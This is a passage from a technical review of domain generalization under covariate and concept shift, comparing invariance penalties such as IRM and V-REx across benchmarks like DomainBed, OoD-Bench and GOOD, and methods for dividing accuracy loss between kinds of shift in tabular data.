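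Accuracy was up to 13 points lower with the wrong constraints than with the right one, but all of them still beat ERM's 65.5%. This is partly because Kaur and colleagues chose settings on validation data that resembled the test environment, which favours a mild penalty when the constraint is wrong. As they raised the penalty weight, accuracy under a wrong constraint fell below 40%. In a version where both lighting and camera angle shift, swapping the roles of the two attributes lowered CACM's accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%, about level with ERM's 64.0%.

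### When nobody knows the graph

All of this advice requires knowing the causal graph, and experts can disagree about it. Wang and Veitch say that many benchmark tasks are anticausal, with the label causing the input. Zhang and colleagues model image classification with the label generated from the core factors of the image, much as an annotator looks at an animal and writes down its name. In their model, a single change in how core and non-core factors occur together can produce both covariate shift and concept shift, while P(Y | core factors) stays fixed. Sufficiency is therefore the appropriate condition under their model, whereas separation is appropriate if the same photographs are treated as anticausal.

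Kaur and colleagues reply that one needs to know only the type of relation between each attribute and the label, which is easier than knowing the whole graph. For example, staining methods that differ between hospitals may be unrelated to the diagnosis. Data can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. Telling the other three types apart generally requires human judgment, though data can be enough under special conditions, including that the causal features don't vary with the environment and that all the attributes associated with the label are of one type.

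*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) proposes SaCRL, a method meant to select the right criterion from the data. It measures how far the current features violate each of the three criteria and penalizes mostly the smallest violation. The idea is that predictive features can satisfy the right criterion, whereas satisfying a wrong one requires discarding information about the label. The objective must also include the prediction loss, because constant features satisfy both independence and separation.

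On synthetic data from the three graph families, the method identified the right family in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 records and at least 95% with 5,000. On five benchmarks built from published medical and biological networks, none of them anticausal, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs.

The results on images are much less clear. On PACS, the method selected sufficiency when photographs or cartoons were held out, and separation when paintings or sketches were held out. Any two of these training sets share two of their three environments, so the choice depends heavily on the third. A statistical test also rejected an exact fit for every criterion in all four cases, and Behnam and Wang describe the selection as only the closest structure.

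On Colored MNIST, the method selected separation in 92% of runs, which the researchers count as correct. But a model that uses only shape satisfies all three criteria on that dataset, as in pair B, so the data cannot establish which graph is true. The method's test accuracy was 45.2%, against 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. All three are below the 50% expected from random guessing, even though the researchers chose the penalty weight by test accuracy. A baseline that always enforces separation scored only 10.3%, so enforcing the supposedly correct criterion did not help by itself.

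SaCRL beats ERM by 2 to 4 points on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome when all methods use the same fixed image features. In one test on PACS photographs where the feature extractor was also trained, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

### Asking for less invariance

Two other papers from 2026 weaken the requirement. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow P(Y|X) to change between environments, provided that one part of it stays fixed and that unlabelled inputs from the new environment reveal the rest. They write

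P_e(Y = y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x)),

where ρ is the same everywhere and ψ may differ between environments but does not depend on the label.

The hospital test gives the simplest case. Suppose a third hospital has no diagnoses yet, but 82% of its patients test positive. If q is the share of sick patients, then

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.82,

so q = 0.9, and Bayes' rule gives the chance of disease for each test result. Here ψ is the share of positive tests, which needs no diagnoses, and ρ is the calculation that turns this share into a probability of disease.

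Goddard and Xiang's own example does this separately at each value of another feature X1, such as exposure. They assume that the label has an effect X2, and that the average of X2 given X1 and the label is the same function in every environment. They compute the average of X2 at each value of X1 from the unlabelled data, then solve the equation for P(Y|X1). This allows the process that produces the label to change, as in pair C, whereas most invariance methods exclude such changes.

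The method needs data from the new environment, which domain generalization normally rules out, and at least one effect that is stable. If the test's accuracy at the third hospital had fallen to 80% without anyone noticing, 74% of patients would test positive and the calculation would give q = 0.8. The method is also sensitive to sampling error when the effect differs little between classes. With agreement of 55% instead of 90%, an error of 1 point in the share of positive tests becomes an error of 10 points in q. Goddard and Xiang report that their method consistently beat the baselines they tried, both on simulated data and on measurements from a light tunnel in which experimenters control the shifts.

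The other proposal keeps separation but enforces it only among groups of similar environments. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best features satisfying separation exactly across a set of environments can never carry more information about the label when environments are added to the set, because each new environment only adds requirements. Five environments give 10 pairs to align, and ten give 45.

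Losing information is sometimes acceptable, though. With only the first hospital of pair B, nothing rules out the laboratory reading, and the best risk is 0.5. Adding the second hospital rules it out and raises the best risk to 1, which is the intended tradeoff for robustness. The theorem shows that global invariance loses information, but not whether that information would have helped in a new environment.

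The method splits the work among several sub-networks, called experts. A router assigns each expert a weight based on the input. Within each class, the penalty aligns two environments only to the extent that the router sends both to the same expert. Further loss terms balance the use of the experts and make their outputs differ.

In the experiments with a fixed training budget, test accuracy under global invariance first rose with the number of training environments and then fell, while the new method's accuracy declined less. Each environment receives less training as the number of environments grows, which may explain part of the fall. The router must also assign inputs from a new environment to experts without labels. If a new hospital's laboratory works differently from all those in training, none of the learned groups fits it.

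## Benchmarks that separate the two kinds of shift

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare methods on equal terms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms on seven datasets, with three ways of choosing settings, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the state of the art on every dataset. But the datasets may contain different kinds of shift, and a penalty that helps under one kind and harms under another could match ERM on average. Later researchers therefore measured the kind of shift in each dataset or created the shift themselves.

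### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, compare a training distribution p with a test distribution q. They set aside the features that cause the label and sort the values z of the other features into two sets. S contains the values that occur on one side only. T contains the values that occur on both sides but with a different P(Y|z). Each set gives one measure:

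diversity shift = ½ Σ_S |p(z) − q(z)|

correlation shift = ½ Σ_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

For continuous features, the sums over z become integrals. Both measures lie between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to values of z that are rare in either training or test. The definitions assume that each label has the same frequency in training and test, which can be achieved by reweighting the records.

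Suppose snow appears in 20% of training photographs but no test photographs, and sand appears in 60% of test photographs but no training photographs. The diversity shift is then (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. For correlation shift, suppose images come in two equally common colours, and the colour matches the label in 85% of training images and 10% of test images. The probability of each label given a colour changes by 0.75, which is also the correlation shift.

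These measures differ from covariate and concept shift. If 10% of patients smoke at one hospital and 50% at another, and smoking has the same relation to disease at both, smoking adds nothing to either measure. The measures therefore miss invariant covariate shift, which misleads V-REx when label noise is uneven. Diversity shift is narrower than covariate shift because its formula counts only values that one side lacks, although *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes it as a generalization of covariate shift.

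Correlation shift can also be large when there is no concept shift in the full input. In Ahuja and colleagues' covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, for example, colour alone has a correlation shift of 0.75.

To estimate the two measures, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict a record's environment from its input and label. They use eight numbers from inside the network as the features, estimate their densities in each environment, and apply the formulas. The table gives some of their results.

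| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from hospitals) | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Most of these datasets have almost entirely one kind of shift, but the estimates are rough. Camelyon17's value exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1 and has an error of 0.80, and single runs on PACS with other networks gave values as high as 2.7. A correlation shift of zero is also weak evidence when diversity shift is high, because the formula measures label changes only at shared feature values, and few of those remain.

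### How the methods score on each side

Ye and colleagues then ran ERM and 15 other methods on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, which mostly belongs to women in the training data. In NICO, animals and vehicles appear against different backgrounds, and the pairing reverses at test time. A method scores +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if it is below, and 0 otherwise. The first table gives accuracies in percent for the datasets with mainly diversity shift.

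| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 0 |
| V-REx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | −1 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | −1 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | −1 |
| IGA | 80.9 | 63.6 | 41.3 | 95.1 | 0 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | +2 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 0 |
| DANN | 81.1 | 62.9 | 39.5 | 94.9 | −2 |

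The second covers the correlation side.

| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
| V-REx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| Group DRO | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |
| IGA | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 | −1 |
| MMD | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| CORAL | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 | −1 |
| DANN | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 | −3 |

None of the 15 methods has a positive score on both kinds of dataset. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test every method on both kinds, and should find out which shift they face before choosing a method. They did not test Fishr or any information-bottleneck penalty.

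The contrast looks sharper in the scores than in the accuracies. MMD scores +1 on PACS for an accuracy gain of 0.2 points and −1 on Terra Incognita for a drop of 4.3 points. Its total score on the diversity side is +2, but its average accuracy there is 69.7%, below ERM's 70.5%. On the correlation side, the +1 scores of V-REx and group DRO come entirely from Colored MNIST, where group DRO is still less accurate than guessing.

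The results agree only partly with the linear example. V-REx and IRM gain a lot on Colored MNIST, the image counterpart of pair B, and little or nothing on the datasets with diversity shift. IGA also finds the causal predictor in pair B, but it does no better than ERM on Colored MNIST. DANN makes the features independent of the environment. A shape-based classifier meets that criterion on Colored MNIST, yet DANN's accuracy there is lower than ERM's.

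The training environments in CelebA and NICO may differ too little for the penalties to be effective. In CelebA's two training environments, a rule that predicts hair colour from gender would be wrong on 3.8% and 7.6% of images, while in Colored MNIST a rule that predicts the label from colour is wrong on 10% and 20%. The squared gap between the risks, which V-REx penalizes, is therefore about seven times smaller in CelebA.

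### Covariate and concept splits of the same data

PACS and Colored MNIST differ in much more than their kind of shift. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, avoid this problem by building both kinds of shift from the same data. Their benchmark consists of 11 graph datasets, in which nodes and links represent molecules, citation networks, parsed sentences and so on. For each dataset they choose one or two features that should not affect the label, such as a molecule's size or a sentence's length. Each feature then gives two splits:

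- In a covariate split, training, validation and test data have different values of the feature. For example, a graph version of coloured digits has five colours in training, a sixth in validation and a seventh in test.
- In a concept split, the same values occur throughout, but their correlation with the label changes. Each colour strongly predicts one digit in training, weakly predicts it in validation and is unrelated to it in test.

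Gui and colleagues generate whatever graphs a split needs when they use synthetic data. With real data, they make covariate splits by sorting the graphs by the feature and cutting the list, and they make concept splits by including each graph with a probability that depends on its feature and label.

The covariate splits can create large differences between training and test data. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a synthetic dataset in which training graphs have 6 to 45 nodes and test graphs have 68 to 155.

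Gui and colleagues acknowledge that their concept splits also change P(X). For example, if red goes with the digit 3 in training but not at test, the share of images that show a red 3 changes. They assume that the invariant features fully determine the label, so P(Y|X) for the complete input never changes, and by the strict definition their concept splits are also covariate shift. The splits do change P(Y|feature) for the colour, size or length, as in Ye and colleagues' correlation shift.

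*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) objects that this design works properly only with synthetic graphs or with synthetic features added to real graphs. Real features seldom separate neatly into those that matter for the label and those that don't.

The table shows results from four of the datasets. The HIV task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits the virus, and the motif task is to identify a small pattern attached to a larger base graph. DIR is a graph method that selects part of each graph to base its prediction on and trains on altered combinations of the parts. Higher numbers are better.

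| Feature | Split | ERM | IRM | V-REx | DANN | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | covariate | 81.3 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 77.7 |
| Sentence length | concept | 72.4 | 77.5 | 73.2 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Molecule size (HIV) | covariate | 59.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| Molecule size (HIV) | concept | 63.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 65.3 | 72.6 |
| Base graph (motifs) | covariate | 68.7 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 65.5 | 61.5 |
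| Base graph (motifs) | concept | 81.4 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 72.1 |
| Digit colour | covariate | 28.6 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| Digit colour | concept | 42.9 | 42.8 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 22.7 |

The ranking of some methods depends on the kind of shift. On sentences, IRM beats ERM by 5 points under concept shift but trails it by more than a point under covariate shift. DIR leads by 9 points on the HIV concept split and trails on the covariate split. But this pattern does not hold across datasets. V-REx and IRM lose 3 points on the HIV concept split, where they should help, and gain 2 to 3 points on the motif covariate split.

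Win counts do not settle whether V-REx is better suited to covariate shift or concept shift. It has the best result on 7 of the 34 shifted splits, 5 of them covariate splits, which suggests that it suits covariate shift. But it beats ERM on 9 of 17 covariate splits and 12 of 17 concept splits, which suggests the opposite. IRM beats ERM on 5 covariate splits and 8 concept splits. Most of the differences are below one point, so these counts are weak evidence.

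The coloured digits are the most surprising case, since V-REx gains at least 26 points over ERM on the original Colored MNIST but 0.4 here. The reason may be that Gui and colleagues deliberately gave the training environments of a concept split similar correlations, because mixing different ones would have weakened the shift between training and test. This leaves little difference between the training environments for the penalties to act on. In pair B, suppose s2² rose from 1 to 1.2 at the second hospital instead of to 4. The V-REx penalty on any given b would be 225 times smaller, even if the laboratory at a future hospital were just as bad.

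### When features come from neighbours

In a citation network, a paper's subject depends partly on the papers it is linked to, so graph networks compute a node's features by combining those of its neighbours. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) shows that V-REx and IRMv1 can fail when networks combine features this way, even on problems they would otherwise solve.

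Their simplest covariate-shift model has no graph:

Y = X1 + n1, X2 = n2 + ε,

where n1 and n2 are noise and ε has a mean μ that depends on the environment. X2 has nothing to do with the label. For a predictor θ1X1 + θ2X2, the risk is quadratic in μ, and the coefficient of μ² is θ2². If the environments differ only in μ, three values of μ are therefore enough to make V-REx drop X2, as in Krueger and colleagues' first theorem. IRMv1 drops it for the same reason. ERM would also drop it, given enough data, because X2 carries no information about the label. In pair A, by contrast, X2 is an effect of the label, and all three methods keep it.

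Now let the label depend on neighbours:

Y = A^k X1 + n1,

where the matrix A describes the links and A^k X1 combines the values of X1 up to k steps away. Suppose the network combines them over s steps instead. If it ignores X2, a non-zero θ1 satisfies the IRMv1 condition only if

θ1 = ⟨A^k X1, A^s X1⟩ / ‖A^s X1‖².

When s = k, the right-hand side is 1 in every environment. Otherwise it depends on the pattern of links, which can differ between environments. Suppose a disease depends on the exposure of a patient's direct contacts, but the model also includes contacts of contacts. The sum over direct contacts and the model's sum may be nearly proportional in a village where everyone knows everyone, but only loosely related in a city, so the best coefficient differs between the two. Using the wrong depth thus turns an invariant cause into a feature whose relation to the label changes, and the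 penalty discourages its use.

For graph networks that can learn the right depth, Wang and colleagues prove that the penalties have several solutions, including some with θ2 ≠ 0, because neither penalty constrains depth enough. Their covariate-shift proofs minimize the penalty alone, without the average-risk term in the full objective. That term would normally favour the right depth, so the proofs do not show that training must end with a spurious solution.

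Wang and colleagues propose aligning the features of nodes of the same class from different environments, which enforces separation. They tested this on four GOOD datasets with an attention-based network. The table gives average test accuracies in percent.

| Method | Covariate splits | Concept splits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.7 | 59.6 |
| IRM | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| V-REx | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| IGA | 57.8 | 59.7 |
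| CORAL | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Alignment within classes | 59.7 | 60.9 |

The three penalties on risks and gradients perform nearly the same as ERM on both kinds of split. V-REx's gain of 0.7 points under covariate shift comes almost entirely from two small datasets, where its results vary by 3 and 8 points between runs. Alignment within classes does better, but a strong penalty can sharply reduce its accuracy. On a synthetic task with four classes, a penalty weight of 0.5 reduced accuracy to 25%, no better than guessing, because the invariant features had also become nearly the same for every node.

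### Three controlled shifts in images

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, controlled the shift in six image datasets. Each image has a label and one other recorded attribute, such as shape and colour, and every combination is equally common at test time. The training data depart from this in one of three ways:

- *Spurious correlation*: the attribute and the label go together.
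- *Low-data drift*: some values of the attribute are rare.
- *Unseen data shift*: some values are missing.

The first resembles correlation shift and the third resembles diversity shift. Low-data drift only changes how often shared values occur, so the measures of Ye and colleagues would not detect it. When an image clearly shows an object's shape and colour, all three are covariate shift in the strict sense, because the image determines the shape.

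Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, including IRM, CORAL and DANN but not V-REx. The best method depended on the type of shift. CycleGAN, which learns to redraw an image with a different value of the attribute, did best under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did best under low-data drift. Pretraining and simple image augmentation, such as random crops, did best when some attribute values were missing from the training data.

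Rankings also changed between datasets with the same kind of shift. When some hospitals were missing from the training data in Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN did best, and pretraining did not help. Random colour changes lowered accuracy on those tissue images but were essential on two of the synthetic datasets. On a dataset of simple shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. Which method works therefore depends on both the kind of shift and how easily a network learns the feature it needs.

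Methods designed for domain generalization gave limited improvements and rarely did much better than augmentation. DANN was the best of them, mainly when attribute values were rare or missing. In OoD-Bench it scored −2 for diversity shift, although there too it did slightly better than ERM on Camelyon17.

### Validation data and tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Pair B shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose someone trains V-REx with λ = 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1000 and keeps the model with the lowest risk on validation data.

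| Validation data from | Chosen λ | Risk at s2² = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| the two training hospitals | 0 | 8.67 |
| another hospital, with s2² = 6 | 100 | 2.02 |
| the test hospital, with s2² = 100 | 1000 | 1.21 |

ERM minimizes the average training risk, so with enough data, validation on the training environments will always select λ = 0. It can select a positive λ only when data are limited and the penalty happens to reduce overfitting.

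The same thing happens on images. In the DomainBed results reported earlier, V-REx beat ERM on Colored MNIST by 0.1 points when Krueger and colleagues chose models with training-environment data, and by 9.2 points when Ramé and colleagues chose them with test-environment data.

This complicates the comparison in OoD-Bench. Ye and colleagues used training-environment validation for PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, test-environment validation for Colored MNIST and CelebA, and a separate validation environment for Camelyon17 and NICO. They had good reason to avoid validating on training-environment data under correlation shift, because it can reward spurious features, but the two groups of datasets therefore differ in model selection as well as in shift. Some of V-REx's advantage on the correlation-shift datasets may come from the validation data.

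GOOD isolates the effect of validation data by applying both rules to ERM. On the HIV concept split by molecule size, ERM scores 44.8 when the stopping point is chosen using in-distribution validation data, and 63.3 when it is chosen using data with a different correlation. This 18.5-point gain is larger than any that V-REx or IRM achieves over ERM in the benchmark. On the covariate split by size, the gain is only 1.5 points. The choice of validation data therefore matters most where a spurious feature can raise the validation score.

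Validation data are only part of the explanation, however. Gui and colleagues used shifted validation data to choose models for every method, and V-REx and IRM still scored close to ERM on most splits.

The search over settings can also affect the result. For V-REx, Ye and colleagues drew λ from between 0.1 and 100,000 and the step at which the full penalty begins from between 1 and 10,000. They tried 20 random combinations of these, the learning rate and other settings. ERM has no λ or penalty step, so 20 trials search its options more thoroughly. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds did not reproduce the combinations behind its published results. A new method compared with those results may therefore have been tested with different combinations from its rivals.

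### Pretraining and architecture

A better starting network can leave less for a penalty to improve. Ye and colleagues chose a small network partly because larger ones are generally more robust, which would make differences between methods harder to see. Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining often helped more than any domain generalization method. Behnam and Wang's method beat ERM on photographs, but not in the one test where they also trained the feature extractor.

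*Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (Niv and Rabin, 2025) compared a standard graph network trained with CORAL or DANN to networks trained with plain ERM that let every node attend to every other node. The attention-based networks generally did better on four of GOOD's covariate splits, and those that also used information from neighbours were the most reliable. Niv and Rabin conclude that the choice of network can matter more than the choice of domain generalization method. They tested only covariate shift, so their results do not show whether a better network also relies less on a feature whose correlation with the label will reverse.

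## Which kind of shift real datasets show

Benchmark designers usually know which kind of shift they have built, but a hospital that buys a model sees only that the model makes more mistakes on the hospital's patients than on those in the training data. The extra mistakes may come from a different mix of patients, a different relation between inputs and labels, or both. The cause affects whether any penalty could have prevented them. Researchers have developed ways to estimate how much each shift contributes to the extra mistakes, and have applied them mostly to tabular data, such as census records.

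### Dividing a loss of accuracy

Most of this evidence comes from a method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). The method compares a trained model's loss in the training environment with its loss in one new environment. It needs labelled records from both, but only enough from the new environment to evaluate a model, which is usually far fewer than training would require.

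To measure the effect of concept shift alone, one has to compare the model's errors in the two environments on the same mix of inputs. This is possible only for inputs that occur in both. Cai and colleagues therefore define a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both environments. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in the training and new environments, the shared density is proportional to

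p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The rise in loss is then the sum of three changes:

1. The mix of inputs goes from the training mix to the shared mix, while the errors at each input stay as in training. This is covariate shift towards harder cases that the training data already contained.
2. The errors at each input go from their training values to their new values, while the mix stays at the shared one. This is concept shift.
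3. The mix goes from the shared mix to the new one, with the new errors. This is covariate shift towards inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Suppose a hospital model has these error rates:

| | Under 60 | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, training hospital | 80% | 20% |
| Share of patients, new hospital | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate, training hospital | 5% | 20% |
| Error rate, new hospital | 10% | 30% |

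The formula gives 0.16 for both age groups, so the shared mix is half and half. The average error is 8% at the training hospital, 12.5% with the shared mix and the training errors, 20% with the shared mix and the new errors, and 26% at the new hospital. Of the 18 extra points, 4.5 come from switching to the shared mix, 7.5 from concept shift, and 6 from switching to the new hospital's mix. Concept shift thus accounts for 42% of the increase in error.

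Tabulating the densities like this is impossible with many inputs, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict, from the inputs alone, which environment a record came from. They weight each training record by the probability that it came from the new environment, and each new record by the probability that it came from the training environment. Unlike density ratios, these weights never exceed 1. In the example, older patients at the training hospital get a weight of 0.8 and younger ones 0.2, which again makes the mix half and half.

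They checked the method on US census data, in cases where they knew what had changed. The model predicts whether a person has a job. The last column gives accuracy in the new environment before and after applying a remedy that fits the diagnosis.

| Training data | New data | Main diagnosis | Remedy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | concept shift | record education | 61% to 70% |
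| only people up to 25 | all ages | covariate shift, inputs rare or absent in training | collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| too many people up to 25 | all ages | covariate shift | reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

Cai and colleagues also used the method to explain why DANN, which makes the features hard to tell apart between environments, did no better than ERM at classifying land use from satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the new ones from 2016 or later, and the mix of world regions differed. The researchers divided each network's drop in performance between covariate shift and concept shift, using the network's own features as the inputs. Covariate shift in the features reduced DANN's performance less than ERM's, as intended, but concept shift reduced it much more. Aligning the features had apparently matched images with different labels.

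### What the division can get wrong

The split depends on which mix the comparison uses. In the example with two age groups, concept shift would account for 6 points under the training hospital's mix and 9 under the new hospital's. Cai and colleagues say they reached similar qualitative conclusions with the other shared distributions they tried.

A lack of overlap is a more serious problem. Suppose the training hospital treats nobody over 60. The shared distribution then contains only younger patients, and every extra error among older patients at the new hospital counts as covariate shift, even if the disease follows different rules in those patients. If the two environments have no inputs in common, the shared distribution doesn't exist. Raw photographs from two cameras can come close to this, which is one reason to use a network's features instead. The result then depends on those features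 as well as the data, as the DANN example shows.

The method can also count label shift as concept shift. The earlier test is right for 95% of the sick and 80% of the healthy. If 90% of patients are sick at the training hospital and 50% at the new one, the error of a model that follows the test rises from 6.5% to 12.5%. Splitting the 6-point rise by test result attributes 3.1 points to the first change, 5.3 to concept shift and −2.4 to the third, even though only the share of sick patients changed. Cai and colleagues note that one can diagnose label shift by using the label in place of the inputs. This gives the right answer here because the error rate within each class is the same at both hospitals.

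Even a correct diagnosis of concept shift doesn't identify the right penalty. In the linear example, training on the first hospital alone gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in both pair B and pair C. At the second hospital, the risk rises by 0.75, from 0.5 to 1.25. In both pairs, about 0.53 of that increase comes from concept shift and 0.22 from covariate shift. The split is the same because the two inputs have the same joint distribution at the second hospital in both pairs, and the model's errors depend on them in the same way. Yet V-REx with a large λ selects the causal predictor in pair B and the laboratory reading in pair C.

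### Measures that pair up records

The optimal-transport measure in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) doesn't require overlap. Chen and Xia (2025) published an earlier version in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, so the two papers amount to one line of evidence. Their algorithm, DataShifts, matches records from the two environments so that matched inputs are as close as possible on average. A small extra term makes the matching unique. DataShifts then measures covariate shift by the average distance between matched inputs and concept shift by the average distance between matched labels.

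Chen and Xia prove that

new error ≤ training error + L_h L′ × covariate shift + L × concept shift,

where L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with the input, and L′ and L limit how fast the loss can change with the output and the label. They also correct a bias that arises with many input variables, where even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. They split each environment's sample in half and use the distance between the halves to estimate how much of the apparent shift is due to sampling.

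Chen and Xia applied the algorithm to a public contest to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state. The data cover 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. A network trained on 60 families made predictions for the other 120, and the estimated bound was generally slightly above the actual error. They conclude that large concept shift between families explains why thousands of contestants failed to find a model that worked on new families.

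That conclusion depends on what the measure counts as concept shift. Suppose exposure is the only recorded input in pair A. Severity then depends on exposure in the same way at both hospitals, so there is no concept shift in the usual sense. But exposure is spread twice as widely at the second hospital, so the best matching pairs each patient with exposure x to one with exposure 2x. Their expected severities differ by |x|, which averages 0.80, so the measured concept shift is 0.80, as large as the covariate shift. If enzyme families differ greatly in their inputs, part of their measured concept shift may arise the same way.

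Label noise adds a further bias because the estimator compares individual labels. If a quarter of binary labels are wrong at random, two patients with identical inputs have different labels 37.5% of the time, so the estimate of concept shift is 0.375 even when nothing has changed. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is zero without label noise and otherwise at most the sum of the root-mean-square errors of the best possible predictors in the two environments.

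They also computed the bound repeatedly during training on Colored MNIST and PACS, for ERM and for two methods that align features, CORAL and MMD. On Colored MNIST, the bound followed the test error closely, and both tended to be lower for CORAL and MMD than for ERM. On PACS, the bound was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the error within each run. These results support using the bound as a warning of high error, but they don't test how well it separates the two kinds of shift.

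### Shifts between states and cities

Researchers in this field have studied tabular data less than images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced 15 binary prediction tasks partly to address this gap, because people use tabular data for decisions such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues presented WhyShift, the largest attempt to classify the shifts in real datasets. They used five datasets: three US census tasks (income, public health insurance and moving home), taxi journeys, and traffic accidents. They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, and applied the method of Cai and colleagues to XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees.

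The table gives their results for seven shifts. The last column, R², measures how well a straight line predicts accuracy in the new environment from accuracy in the training environment, across all methods and settings. A value of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
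| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Concept shift accounts for most of the loss in all five moves between places, but for little of it when the same task moves from 2010 to 2017. Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift, a shift in age, because none of their natural shifts between places were mainly covariate shift. People aged 25 or under make up 80% of its training data and 20% of its test data.

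Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and test environments. In their introduction, they attribute the loss primarily to concept shift in 80% of these pairs. In a later section, they report that concept shift explains over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, and over 60% of the loss in 70.2%. The 80% and 87.2% figures don't quite agree, but both are large majorities.

These shares cover only large losses, so they may not apply to pairs of states where a model transfers well. All 169 pairs come from seven settings, each with one training environment and several possible test environments, so the pairs are far from independent. The method can also count label shift as concept shift. For example, the income task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. If far fewer people do in Puerto Rico than in California, some of the 89% may reflect that difference.

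The amount of concept shift also depends on which groups are compared. Liu and colleagues also examined five popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups, including the Adult income data and the COMPAS criminal justice data. They trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. For each benchmark they computed the *relative regret*, which is the model's risk on the new group divided by the lowest risk any model of that type could reach there, minus 1. A value near zero means that training on the new group would hardly have helped. In the linear example, the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 learned at the first hospital have a relative regret at the second hospital of zero in pair A and 56% in pair B. All five benchmarks had small values, so P(Y|X) seems to transfer well between those groups, whereas the same kinds of census task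 show large concept shifts between distant places.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), a later version of the study, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. It again finds that concept shift is the most common kind. The robust methods it tests are forms of distributionally robust optimization, like group DRO, and minimize the worst risk over a set of possible distributions. They did no better than ordinary training. The model type and settings affected accuracy more than the set of distributions did.

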